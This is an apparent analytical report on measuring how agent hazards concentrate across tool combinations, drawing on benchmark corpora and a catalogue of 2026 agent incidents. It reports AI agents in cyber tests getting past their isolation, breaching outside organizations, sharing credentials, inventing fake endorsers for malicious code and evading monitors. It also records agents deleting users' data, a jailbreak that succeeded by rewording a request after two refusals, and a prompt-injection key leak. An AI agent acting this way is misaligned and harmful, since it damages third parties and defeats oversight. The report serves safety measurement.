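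The second reason is that Anthropic left out clusters with too few distinct calls or too few customers. Suppose the minimum were ten customers (an invented figure), and three hospitals each ran an agent that reads referral letters, looks up patient records and sends mail. Even if these agents together made 50 of the calls in the sample and leaked records every week, the chart would not show this use. Such a rule removes unusual combinations in unusual settings, so some of the empty space in the risky corner may come from the rule rather than from how people use agents.

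Averaging can hide rare events even in the clusters that remain. If 99 calls in a cluster have a risk of 1 and one call has a risk of 10, the cluster's average is 1.09. On the chart, it would look the same as a cluster where nothing had gone wrong.

Even without these problems, the chart would show only single calls, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. If an agent reads a patient's record and emails a summary to a stranger a minute later, the first call may land in a cluster for looking up records and the second in a cluster for sending mail, and each may look harmless on its own. Claude Code sessions can be followed from start to finish, but nearly all of them are software work, which seldom involves hospital records or customers' mail.

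## What do training and test corpora show?

Anthropic could not reliably link its customers' tool calls into sessions. A corpus of trajectories, by contrast, records each task in full, so researchers can see which tools an agent used together and what happened as a result. But its creators chose the tools and tasks, so how often a combination appears in the corpus may not reflect how people use agents.

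### How researchers build a tool-use corpus

ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues released in 2023, is a corpus for training models to call tools. They took the tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data or services from another). They sampled small groups of APIs and had ChatGPT write requests that called for the APIs in each group, rather than collecting requests from users. ChatGPT then searched for a sequence of calls that would fulfil each request, and these sequences became the trajectories.

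This procedure determines in advance which tools appear together. The pool contains only what developers listed on the marketplace, which leaves out most firms' internal files and mailboxes. In ToolBench's G3 subset, each group of tools comes from a single marketplace collection, so tools that share no collection never appear together, even if office workers would often want both. Because ChatGPT wrote each request to suit the tools, the frequency of a combination mostly reflects how often the sampling procedure drew it. If a mail tool and a payments tool were never drawn together, the corpus would contain no payments made on the instructions of a fraudulent email, but we could not infer anything from that absence about how dangerous the pair is.

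### Ordinary tasks that need several capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* reports how often such tasks contain a conjunctive dependency, meaning a result reachable only when two or more capabilities are present together. Spera examined 900 trajectories from ToolBench G3 and TaskBench, another 2023 corpus, which includes graphs of how each task's steps depend on one another. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

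| Corpus | Trajectories | With a conjunctive dependency | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolBench G3 | 500 | 237 | 47.4% | 43.1–51.8% |
| TaskBench | 400 | 146 | 36.5% | 31.9–41.3% |
| Both | 900 | 383 | 42.6% | 39.4–45.8% |

A program found the dependencies using what Spera calls the conjunctive-witness rule. For each trajectory, it lists every capability that the ones present could unlock one at a time. If the trajectory reaches a capability that isn't on this list, the program infers that it needs some set of the others jointly. In Spera's travel example, the program counts booking as dependent on both the optimised price and the visa check if neither is known to unlock it alone.

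The weakness of this rule is that a trajectory doesn't show whether the capabilities present in it were necessary. For example, an agent might check the weather before booking a flight, even though the booking would have gone through anyway. Testing whether the weather tool was necessary would require running the task again without it.

Two people checked the method by labelling a tenth of the trajectories by hand. On the 50 from ToolBench, their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This measures their agreement with each other rather than with the rule, although Spera treats it as support for the rule. For TaskBench, the published graphs serve as the correct answers, and the rule missed no dependency in the sample of 40. If that sample resembled the rest, about 15 of its trajectories had a dependency, and finding all 15 is compatible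 with a true miss rate of up to about 18%. A count of misses also doesn't measure false alarms. *Safety is Non-Compositional* acknowledges that the rule may systematically count too many or too few dependencies.

The paper announces results for four corpora, but its March 2026 version lists two of them, AgentBench and Gorilla, as pending. These two would be a better test because other people have already specified what some of the tasks require. For example, AgentBench's operating-system and database tasks come with formal preconditions.

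The percentages also depend on the data chosen. Spera used the part of TaskBench whose tasks form directed acyclic graphs, in which one step can depend on several earlier ones. TaskBench also has simple chains, where each step depends only on the one before, and a sample of those would have contained few or no conjunctive dependencies. ToolBench trajectories have only about three API calls each, by Spera's figures, so they could hardly reveal a dependency on six capabilities.

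The 42.6% is not the share of tasks that are dangerous, because a conjunctive dependency is not a hazard. We also can't use it to judge concentration, because the paper doesn't report how often each combination occurred. If we assign each of the 383 trajectories to one combination, the most common combination could account for anywhere from 0.3% to 100% of them.

Spera also compared planning programs on these tasks. On ToolBench trajectories whose branches finish at different times, a conventional workflow planner started a step without all its prerequisites in 38.2% of conjunctive cases. The hypergraph planner never did, because its design prevents it. These are planning errors, such as trying to book before the visa check is done, and few of them may be dangerous. It is also unclear what total the 38.2% is based on, because Spera reports 280 ToolBench trajectories with branches that finish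 at different times, but found conjunctive dependencies in only 237.

### What attackers go after

*SkillAtlas* (Tian, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest corpus of unsafe behaviour discussed here, and it contains attacks that exploit the skills users add to their agents. Its 3,014 published cases involve 233 skills and 18 models. Each case is a security finding that a reviewer approved for release, and can include several attempts at the same attack.

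Data exfiltration, or sending data where it should not go, makes up 51.4% of the cases. Bias and manipulation make up 24.4%, malware and ransomware 11.4%, and the remaining 386 cases fall into five other categories. These are categories of attack, so their shares depend on what the attackers were trying to do. Many of the attacks were probably automated, because the library's software currently reads only reports in the format used by SkillAttack, a program that searches for ways to misuse skills. If half of such a program's attempts are aimed at stealing data, about half the cases will involve data theft.

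The shares also include failed attacks. Only 1,705 cases (56.6%) succeeded, and Tian and colleagues found that success varied by category, with bias and manipulation succeeding relatively often and data destruction relatively rarely. The number of successes also depended on how many attempts the attacker made. The attacker succeeded on the first attempt in 981 cases, on the second in 473 and on the third in 251. If the attacker had always stopped after one attempt, the library would contain 42.5% fewer successful cases, even with the same agents and tools.

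One published case shows how broad the categories are. An attacker asks an agent to turn a script into an audio clip. The agent refuses twice because the script tells staff to present data misleadingly. The third script makes the same point more gently, as advice to focus on data that support current projects, and the agent produces the clip. The case counts as a successful manipulation of medium severity, although the attacker could have read the script aloud without the agent.

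Tian and colleagues also report which types of tool appear in the evidence for each category. The figures are percentages of cases, and one case can involve several types.

| Category | Command line | Web | Files | Memory | Other agents or sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware and ransomware | 87 | 26 | 62 | 4 | 18 |
| Denial of service | 85 | 13 | 82 | 0 | 10 |
| Data exfiltration | 81 | 25 | 65 | 9 | 19 |
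| Data destruction | 76 | 27 | 56 | 4 | 18 |
| Backdoors | 71 | 25 | 49 | 4 | 16 |
| Phishing | 60 | 30 | 47 | 13 | 30 |
| Poisoning | 57 | 26 | 66 | 7 | 26 |
| Bias and manipulation | 56 | 27 | 56 | 12 | 21 |
| All cases | 74.1 | 25.6 | 61.8 | 8.4 | 19.4 |

This is the closest any of these papers comes to a breakdown by capability, but it reports each type of tool separately, so we can only put wide bounds on the combinations. In data exfiltration, 81% of cases involve a command line and 65% involve files, so between 46% and 65% involve both. The share that involves all three of command line, files and the web could be anywhere from zero to 25%. Even exact shares would be hard to interpret, because an unrestricted command line can provide every part of the lethal trifecta by itself.

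The table also lacks a comparison with harmless sessions. Agents that use skills may run commands in most of their sessions, whether or not anyone attacks them. If 81% of harmless sessions involve a command line, its presence in 81% of thefts does not suggest that the command line makes theft more likely.

### What designers put in

A test corpus measures how well agents, or the programs that monitor them, handle difficult cases. Its designers usually want it to cover many different dangers, so they decide how many examples of each to include.

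For *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,653 tasks for agents that operate a computer. The steps in each task look legitimate separately but together do harm. The tasks cover ten categories of risk and ten attack strategies, so an even spread would put about 27 tasks in each of the 100 pairs of category and strategy. They describe the actual distribution as "intentionally nonuniform". They ran more than 8,000 candidate tasks in a sandbox and discarded those that didn't work or made no sense. Pairs that produced more realistic tasks ended up with more tasks in the final set, so a large count means that a pair was easy to turn into a good test.

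The success rates, by contrast, come from running agents. Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, carried out the harmful goal in 20.4% of tasks in the coding agent Claude Code and 24.1% in the agent framework OpenClaw. Data exfiltration had the highest success rate of the ten categories in Claude Code, at 27.0%, but the third lowest in OpenClaw, at 17.4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 1,000 tasks, with 95 to 115 in each category, so each category's rate would have a margin of error of about seven to nine points, and chance may explain part of the change in rank. Even so, the results don't suggest that any one category is the most dangerous everywhere.

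Li, Luo and colleagues controlled even more of what happens in *ATBench* (2026), a corpus of 1,000 trajectories for testing whether a monitor can tell safe behaviour from unsafe. They drew tools from public APIs and earlier collections, including ToolBench, and added simulated tools where coverage of capabilities or risks was thin. For each trajectory, a planning program received a type of risk and a set of candidate tools, then outlined the task, the tools to be used and the point where things would go wrong. A language model then wrote the user's request, the tool calls, their results and the agent's replies.

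The trajectories in this corpus contain unsafe behaviour because the outlines called for it, and the tools appear together because the planner chose them. The split of 497 unsafe and 503 safe trajectories also reflects the design, since Li and colleagues wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios. If both versions of a scenario use the same tools, every tool combination will have a hazard rate of about 50%, however dangerous it is in reality.

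The corpus also has far too few trajectories to cover most pairs of tools. The pool of 2,084 tools allows about 2.2 million pairs. If each trajectory used five tools, it would contain ten pairs, and the corpus could cover at most 10,000 pairs, or less than half a percent of the total. Li and colleagues warn against treating their distribution as that of deployed agents.

They do show that invented trajectories can be useful for training. They generated 2,000 more, separate from the test corpus, and trained a small model on them to judge safety. Its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark they describe as built from real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. But a model can learn to recognise a rare danger from a corpus in which that danger is common, so this result is not evidence that dangers occur in the corpus at realistic frequencies.

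### A claim to reflect the real world

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that their corpus is "naturally imbalanced to reflect real-world frequencies". They assembled its 1,139 trajectories to test whether a monitor can stop an agent in time. They cite no source for the claim, and the way they built the corpus suggests another explanation for the imbalance.

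The scenarios come from three earlier datasets. One concerns cooking, another laboratory safety and the third the safe use of tools. The cooking and laboratory datasets probably account for many of the burns and overheated machines in the result:

| Hazard | Trajectories | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised financial transactions | 206 | 18.1% |
| Overheated or overloaded equipment | 185 | 16.2% |
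| Burns and scalds | 175 | 15.4% |
| Leaked credentials and privileges | 133 | 11.7% |
| Eight other kinds | 426 | 37.4% |
| Irreversible deletion of digital assets | 14 | 1.2% |

This unevenness more likely comes from the choice of source datasets and the filtering that followed than from real-world frequencies. If it matched real-world frequencies, agents would burn or scald people more than twelve times as often as they irreversibly deleted someone's files. That is very hard to believe when nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering.

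Sun and colleagues also designed their scenarios to lead to harm. They gave each scenario between 12 and 25 tools, always including the one that triggers the hazard, and told the simulated agent to put efficiency ahead of safety. Every trajectory in the finished corpus builds up to a harmful step, so the hazard rate is 100% for every combination of tools. This suits a test of monitors, but it means the corpus can't be used to compare hazard rates across combinations.

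### Skills from real marketplaces

For *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 175,891 skills from two public marketplaces and searched them for hidden dangers, first with a program that looks for suspicious patterns and then with language models. This left 1,799 candidates, about 1% of the total, from which they selected 263 for the corpus. Of these, 139 are malicious in any circumstances and 124 are risky only in some, for instance when the agent goes beyond what the user asked for.

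The 1% counts only the skills that passed the filters, so it is not a reliable estimate of how many published skills are dangerous. The pattern search may have missed dangers that appear only when a skill runs, and people had not yet reviewed the 1,799 candidates. The mix of dangers in the final 263 is an even weaker guide to the marketplaces, because Liu and colleagues used stratified sampling, dividing the candidates into groups and drawing from each. Although the dangers come from published skills, their proportions depend partly on this sampling design.

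Liu and colleagues then gave agents a harmless task to do with each skill. The agents took an unsafe action in 17% to 53% of the tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. These rates apply to agents that already have a risky skill. The rate for users in general would also depend on how often people install such skills, which a count of published skills doesn't measure.

### Can anyone calculate a rate for each combination?

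None of the papers on these five corpora of unsafe behaviour reports a hazard rate for each combination of tools. Some of the trajectories are public, so in principle a researcher could count the combinations. To estimate rates, the researcher would need both harmless and hazardous runs, in the proportions the agents produced.

| Corpus | Main use | Main source of its uneven mix | Harmless runs for comparison |
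| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillAtlas | Recording attacks | Attackers | Only failed attacks |
| AgentHazard | Testing agents | Designers | Only runs in which the attack failed |
| ATBench | Testing monitors | Designers | 503, written to match the unsafe ones |
| PASTABench | Testing monitors | Designers and source datasets | None |
| OpenSkillRisk | Testing agents | Skill publishers and designers | Only runs in which the agent avoided the danger |

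Training corpora don't show how hazards are distributed either. ToolBench records a great deal of ordinary tool use, but it was built to study whether requests succeeded, not whether they did harm. Tian and colleagues also assembled 1,200 labelled examples, mostly to train programs that predict whether a request is risky. They balanced the risky and safe examples, so the proportion of risky ones is again a design choice.

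AgentHazard comes closest to allowing the calculation, because Feng and colleagues ran real agents and released records of their tool calls. But comparing how often runs with different tool combinations ended in harm would be misleading, because an agent that refuses at once calls no tools, while one that complies may read files, run commands and upload the results. Harmful runs would therefore show larger combinations even if the additional tools added no danger.

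Grouping the runs by the agent's tools would avoid this problem, but the experiment wasn't designed to vary the tools. It compares only frameworks. The model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B carried out the harmful goal in 57.8% of tasks in Claude Code, 64.1% in OpenClaw and 74.7% in IFlow. The frameworks differ in their tools, but also in their instructions to the model, their permissions and how they pass requests to tools, so the gap can't be attributed to any combination of capabilities. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 43.0% for Claude Code and 64.2% for IFlow with the same model.

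## Where have real agent incidents occurred?

Most of the agent incidents documented in 2025 and 2026 fall into two groups. In one, agents under test got into the systems of real organizations. In the other, agents doing ordinary work deleted things their users wanted to keep. Unlike the hazards in a corpus, which its makers wrote or looked for, these incidents were unplanned. But the record includes only incidents that someone noticed and made public.

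### Agents that reached real systems during tests

The largest case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had test computers with a command line, Python, a browser and a service for installing software packages, behind controls meant to keep them off the public internet. The agents found a flaw in the package service and used it to get online. They then used credentials that people had left exposed to break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

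The breach depended on internet access, which a list of these agents' capabilities at the start of the test would not have included. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They shared credentials and divided up the work, so this is a single incident.

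OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organizations over six test runs. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The contractor Irregular built all four exercises. In each, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

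Other organizations soon made similar disclosures. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Meta described a breach by one of its models in a statement that appears in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes unsanctioned behaviour in the institute's own tests. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) covers a case in Australia, and Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* covers an October advisory from India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In.

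| Date | Agents | Capabilities involved | Context | Outcome | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Commands, internet | Cyber test | Third parties breached | Anthropic |
| April–July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, a research model | Commands, internet | Cyber tests | Three organizations breached | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | OpenAI research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Commands, browser, package installation; internet gained during the test | Cyber test | Hugging Face breached | OpenAI, METR |
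| July 2026 | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Commands, internet | Cyber test | Attempts against real people and projects, no known harm | AISI |
| Disclosed August 2026 | OpenAI models | Commands, internet | Cyber test | Real website breached | OpenAI |
| Disclosed August 2026 | Meta model | Commands, internet | Cyber test | Outside service breached | The Star |
| Disclosed September 2026 | OpenAI agent | Internet, file access | Australian Medicare statistics portal | Non-public files reached, no patient records found | The Hacker News |
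| Disclosed October 2026 | Agents from several companies | Internet, exposed credentials | Research and evaluation | Indian firms' personal and confidential records read | Aryan |

OpenAI's report on Hugging Face lists the tools its agents had. For most of the other rows, we inferred the capabilities from what the agents did.

Some of the eight rows are related. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional company in one of its exercises shared a name with a real domain, and that models from several customers attacked the real one. Irregular considers its customers' later disclosures to involve the same underlying issue as Anthropic's first disclosure. On that account, the OpenAI and Meta rows for August and four of Anthropic's six runs all resulted from the shared name.

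In some other reports, attackers deployed the agents or fewer facts are established. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an agent allegedly logged in, found a flaw and reached personal data. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a claim from late October that agents got into Anthropic's systems through third-party software. CERT-In found criminals using agents with ready-made intrusion tools against Indian companies. When attackers run the agent, they choose its tools, so operators can't learn from such cases which capability combinations to avoid granting.

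### Accidents in ordinary work

Agents doing ordinary work have mostly made the news by deleting data. The Japanese technology site @IT collected several cases in *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. The April and October cases in the table below come from Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026), Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The most recent case comes from Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

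| Date | Agent | Capabilities involved | Context | Outcome | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Replit's coding agent | Changing a live database | Building a product | Over 1,200 records destroyed | @IT |
| December 2025 | Claude Code | Commands | Tidying an old project | User's home folder erased | @IT |
| April 2026 | Cursor's coding agent | Deleting stored data | Company software | Database erased in nine seconds | Mallett |
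| Reported October 2026 | Claude Code | Commands | Developer's own computer | 48,218 working files deleted | Infobae |
| Reported October 2026 | Unidentified agent | Access to a production server | Swedish television producer | Finished season lost, agent's role disputed | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2026 | Claude | File access | Law professor's lecture notes | Files deleted, then recovered | Tom's Hardware |

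The case of the 48,218 files shows how little an agent needs to cause such an accident. According to the developer's Reddit post, on which Infobae based its article, he gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of his files. But 614 folders in the copy were links to the originals, so the agent also deleted the originals when it cleared out the copy, which took 103 seconds.

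No attacker was involved, and the hazard required only one capability, although the harm also depended on the links and the lack of a separate backup. The law professor's agent made a similar mistake, but he recovered his files from Dropbox.

Accounts of an incident sometimes differ on whether an agent was to blame. Sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had deleted an entire season of a television show. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system but did not entirely rule out AI. Anyone counting agent incidents would have to decide whether to include this one.

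Having a person approve each action may not protect well against such accidents. @IT describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 1,053 testers used Claude Code and researchers replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, while an automatic filter blocked 89% of the commands. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. In usage data, severe harmful actions that users hadn't asked for were also more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the filter (2.4%), though this is weaker evidence than the experiment because people who choose manual approval may do different work.

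### The UK institute's 122 runs

Most of these reports give no usable count of how often nothing went wrong, but AISI's does. In July 2026, the institute had seven models try to break into simulated networks across 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The table divides the runs by model. AISI gives the totals and the figures for actions, and the other figures are calculated by subtraction.

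| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The actions were clearly concentrated by model. Mythos 5 accounted for 35% of the runs but 89% of the actions, and the exposure-weighted Gini coefficient for affected runs was 0.58. The actions were also concentrated in a few runs, with all of them occurring in 10 of the 122.

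The ten affected runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. If the runs were independent and the two models were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time, but that figure means little when actions in one run can lead to actions in another.

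Misconfigured prompts may also account for part of the gap. In some runs, such a prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. If Mythos 5 received more of these prompts than other models, it would look worse than it is.

We can't tell from the 122 runs which capabilities are dangerous together, because every run had internet access and the classifiers turned off. We would need some runs without internet access, or without a command line, for comparison. The 8% figure also doesn't apply to ordinary use, where people seldom ask an agent to break into a network and the classifiers are normally on.

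Anthropic's break-in rate depends heavily on which runs are included in the denominator. Its first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006 in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found seven such runs in all, or about one in 69 million. Most of the additional transcripts probably offered no chance of a break-in, since only 9.2 million had possible signs of internet access. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted attempts, so their rates aren't comparable.

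### What the test incidents have in common

The test incidents appear to follow a pattern in which the agents could run commands, had or gained internet access, and worked for a long time without supervision. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Irregular says the incidents in its environments occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

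The ability to run commands and access the internet clearly matters, because an agent without a connection can't break into another company's website. The evidence that long runs matter is weaker. If every turn of a 1,000-turn run carried the same small risk, 90% of incidents would still come after the first hundred turns, because 90% of the turns do. Agents doing ordinary work have also deleted files and databases, sometimes in only seconds.

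Many of the agents also faced a task they could not complete as intended, which a list of their tools would not show. METR found that the agents that started looking for a way to cheat in OpenAI's test had usually been given a task that was accidentally impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models toward rule-breaking solutions, but adds that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

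Something similar happened in May 2026, when OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach because its internet access was blocked. The agent tried to break into the package service to get them. The attempt failed, but it suggests that a command line and a blocked route may be enough to prompt this behaviour, even outside a cybersecurity test.

Anthropic later recreated parts of its incidents in simulation. In one exercise that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In other experiments, Mythos 5 stopped when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. These experiments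 varied the model and the information it received but not its tools, so they can't show how much of the danger came from combining the ability to run commands with internet access.

### Who was looking?

Another possible explanation for why so many known break-ins come from cyber tests is that these tests are the most permissive settings in which agents run, the most closely watched, and the most likely to lead to a public report.

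Few people dispute that the test environments are permissive. Willison (2026) calls it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given their open internet access and disabled classifiers. Anthropic says the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. If so, an agent with the same tools in ordinary use would have been much less likely to cause them.

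The timing of the disclosures suggests that the discovery of incidents also depends on whether anyone is looking for them. OpenAI went public on July 21, Anthropic began its search two days later, and it identified three incidents the day after that. One of them had gone unnoticed since January. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins, and neither had any of the affected Indian organizations. Hugging Face did notice the attack on it, and disclosed it before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible.

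Outsiders therefore learn of most such break-ins only if the company that ran the agent keeps records, searches them and chooses to publish. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* points out that governments depend on these voluntary disclosures. The public list is almost certainly incomplete. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. According to The Record, Irregular has not said how many incidents occurred in its tests. METR acknowledges that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this concern influenced how it wrote its own, though it stands by its conclusions.

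Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is the best evidence that attention alone doesn't explain the pattern. The search covered training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and it found no other case as severe. So at least within Anthropic's records, the break-ins seem to be concentrated in cyber tests, where the prompt tells the model to attack something.

The search had limits. It began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would not have found an agent that wiped local files. Claude did the second stage of the review, and Anthropic found that another set of its automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Most of the records Anthropic names come from testing and training, so they provide little evidence about customers' agents.

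Reporting probably distorts the list of ordinary accidents in a different way, since data theft could be much more common than data deletion and still produce fewer news stories. A developer notices at once when his files disappear, but a firm may never learn that its assistant forwarded a confidential letter. The lethal trifecta is rare in the public record of ordinary use, though @IT relays a case from the security company Kaspersky in which an agent read an email with hidden instructions and sent out a private key.

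Most of the deletions involved coding agents, which is partly to be expected because software work accounts for about half of the tool calls in Anthropic's usage data.

### What incident databases record

The OECD's public incident monitor doesn't solve these problems for the recent breaches. Its entries include an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. The summaries of the breaches mention internet access and misconfigured tests, but not the agents' tools, permissions or running times.

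The monitor also counts some events twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says that Meta's model modified another company's systems, and treats this as harm to property. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) has the same date but says that no damage occurred. The disagreement may come from the news coverage. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source for the claim that the model changed internal systems, while Meta's statement, quoted in The Star, mentions only that the model exploited a vulnerability. Anthropic's three breaches also have two entries, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

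Other databases have similar weaknesses. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which Giudici and colleagues used, rates types of harm. Bureau of AI's entry *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* describes an attack on an unnamed company. The entry is based on a television interview and notes that nobody has independently verified the account. Errors in news reports can also end up in a database. Mallett's article wrongly describes Cursor as a product that Anthropic operates, so anyone who used it to sort incidents by company would list the April deletion under the wrong one.

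The closest thing to an analysis by capability comes from Docker, whose software can isolate agents from the rest of a computer. @IT reports that Docker examined serious incidents involving coding agents between October 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them into six categories, with examples such as deleted files, leaked secrets and malicious extensions. The categories describe kinds of failure rather than capabilities, and Docker has a commercial interest in failures that isolation would prevent. None of these databases or analyses counts incidents by capability combination.

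Counting combinations by hand from the two tables above would not solve the problem, because reports usually describe the capabilities an agent used to cause harm and leave out the others it held. The test incidents all involve internet access and the deletions don't require it, but these may not be two distinct combinations. Claude Code may well have been online when it deleted the developer's files, and nobody would have mentioned the connection because it played no part in the accident.

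## Why does concentration in a corpus differ from concentration in deployment?

A corpus can record every tool an agent had, as incident reports seldom do, but its makers decide how often each combination appears. To see how this affects concentration, write eᵢ for combination i's share of all sessions and rᵢ for its hazard rate. Its share of hazardous events is then

sᵢ = eᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ eⱼrⱼ

A combination's share is its exposure times its rate, divided by the sum of that product over all combinations. A share calculated from a corpus can therefore be wrong because the exposures, the rates or both are inaccurate in the corpus.

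### The same rates with different shares

Suppose there are only two combinations. A session with A has a 1% chance of a hazardous event, and a session with B has a 10% chance. The corpus divides its sessions evenly between them, but in deployment B makes up only 1% of sessions. Per 10,000 sessions, the expected numbers are:

| | Sessions with A | Sessions with B | Events with A | Events with B | B's share of events |
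| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 | 91% |
| Deployment | 9,900 | 100 | 99 | 10 | 9% |

B is just as dangerous in deployment as in the corpus. But banning it would prevent at most 10 out of 109 events in this deployment, whereas someone who had seen only the corpus would expect a ban to remove nine tenths of the hazards. The overall hazard rate is also higher in the corpus, at 5.5% compared with 1.1% in deployment.

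B's rate is ten times A's, so B causes most of the events only if it makes up more than one in eleven sessions. The makers of a test corpus have good reason to include B much more often than that, because a monitor would have few chances to catch B if it appeared in only one session in a hundred.

### Reweighting a corpus

An analyst who knows how often each combination occurs in deployment can correct for the uneven mix by multiplying each combination's events by its share of deployed sessions divided by its share of corpus sessions. For A the weight is 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and for B it is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The corpus's 50 events with A become 99, and its 500 events with B become 10, which matches the deployment exactly. Pollsters do the same when a sample contains too many pensioners.

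The method works under two conditions. Every combination in deployment must also occur in the corpus, because no weight can turn zero sessions into an estimate. Each combination must also have the same hazard rate in both places. (Shares need slightly less than this. If every rate is twice as high in the corpus, the factor of two cancels out, and the shares are right even though the total is wrong.)

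Both conditions are hard to satisfy at once. If the analyst counts every mail program separately, many deployed combinations will be missing from the corpus. Grouping them all under "reads mail" fills most of the gaps, but then a single rate must cover programs that may differ in important ways, such as whether they load images from outside addresses.

The analyst also needs to know how often each combination is deployed, but published usage figures count tools or calls, not combinations. Some papers don't adjust for deployment frequency. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026) argues about customer-service agents by citing a finding that 42.6% of trajectories in two benchmarks have conjunctive dependencies, though neither benchmark records such agents at work.

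### Combinations that a corpus lacks

*TOUCAN* (2025) describes a training corpus of more than 1.5 million trajectories that use real tools from MCP servers. The project started with about 2,800 servers and kept 871, dropping any that ran only on a user's own machine or required credentials from an outside service. This makes the corpus easier for other researchers to reproduce, but a server that works without a login can't normally read anyone's mailbox. The project also consulted usage statistics when selecting tools, which should bring the mix closer to real use but can't restore the dropped servers.

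Even a corpus that mixes its tools thoroughly can miss combinations that occur in deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tool-use training with 1,107 different tools, about 62 of which were available in an average task. Sixty-two tools form 1,891 pairs, so a few hundred well-chosen tasks could offer the agent every possible pair of the 1,107. But an agent seldom uses every tool available to it, and a tool outside the 1,107 appears in no pair. Stein's collection of published MCP tools is about 160 times as large, though the gap is smaller if we count capabilities instead of tools.

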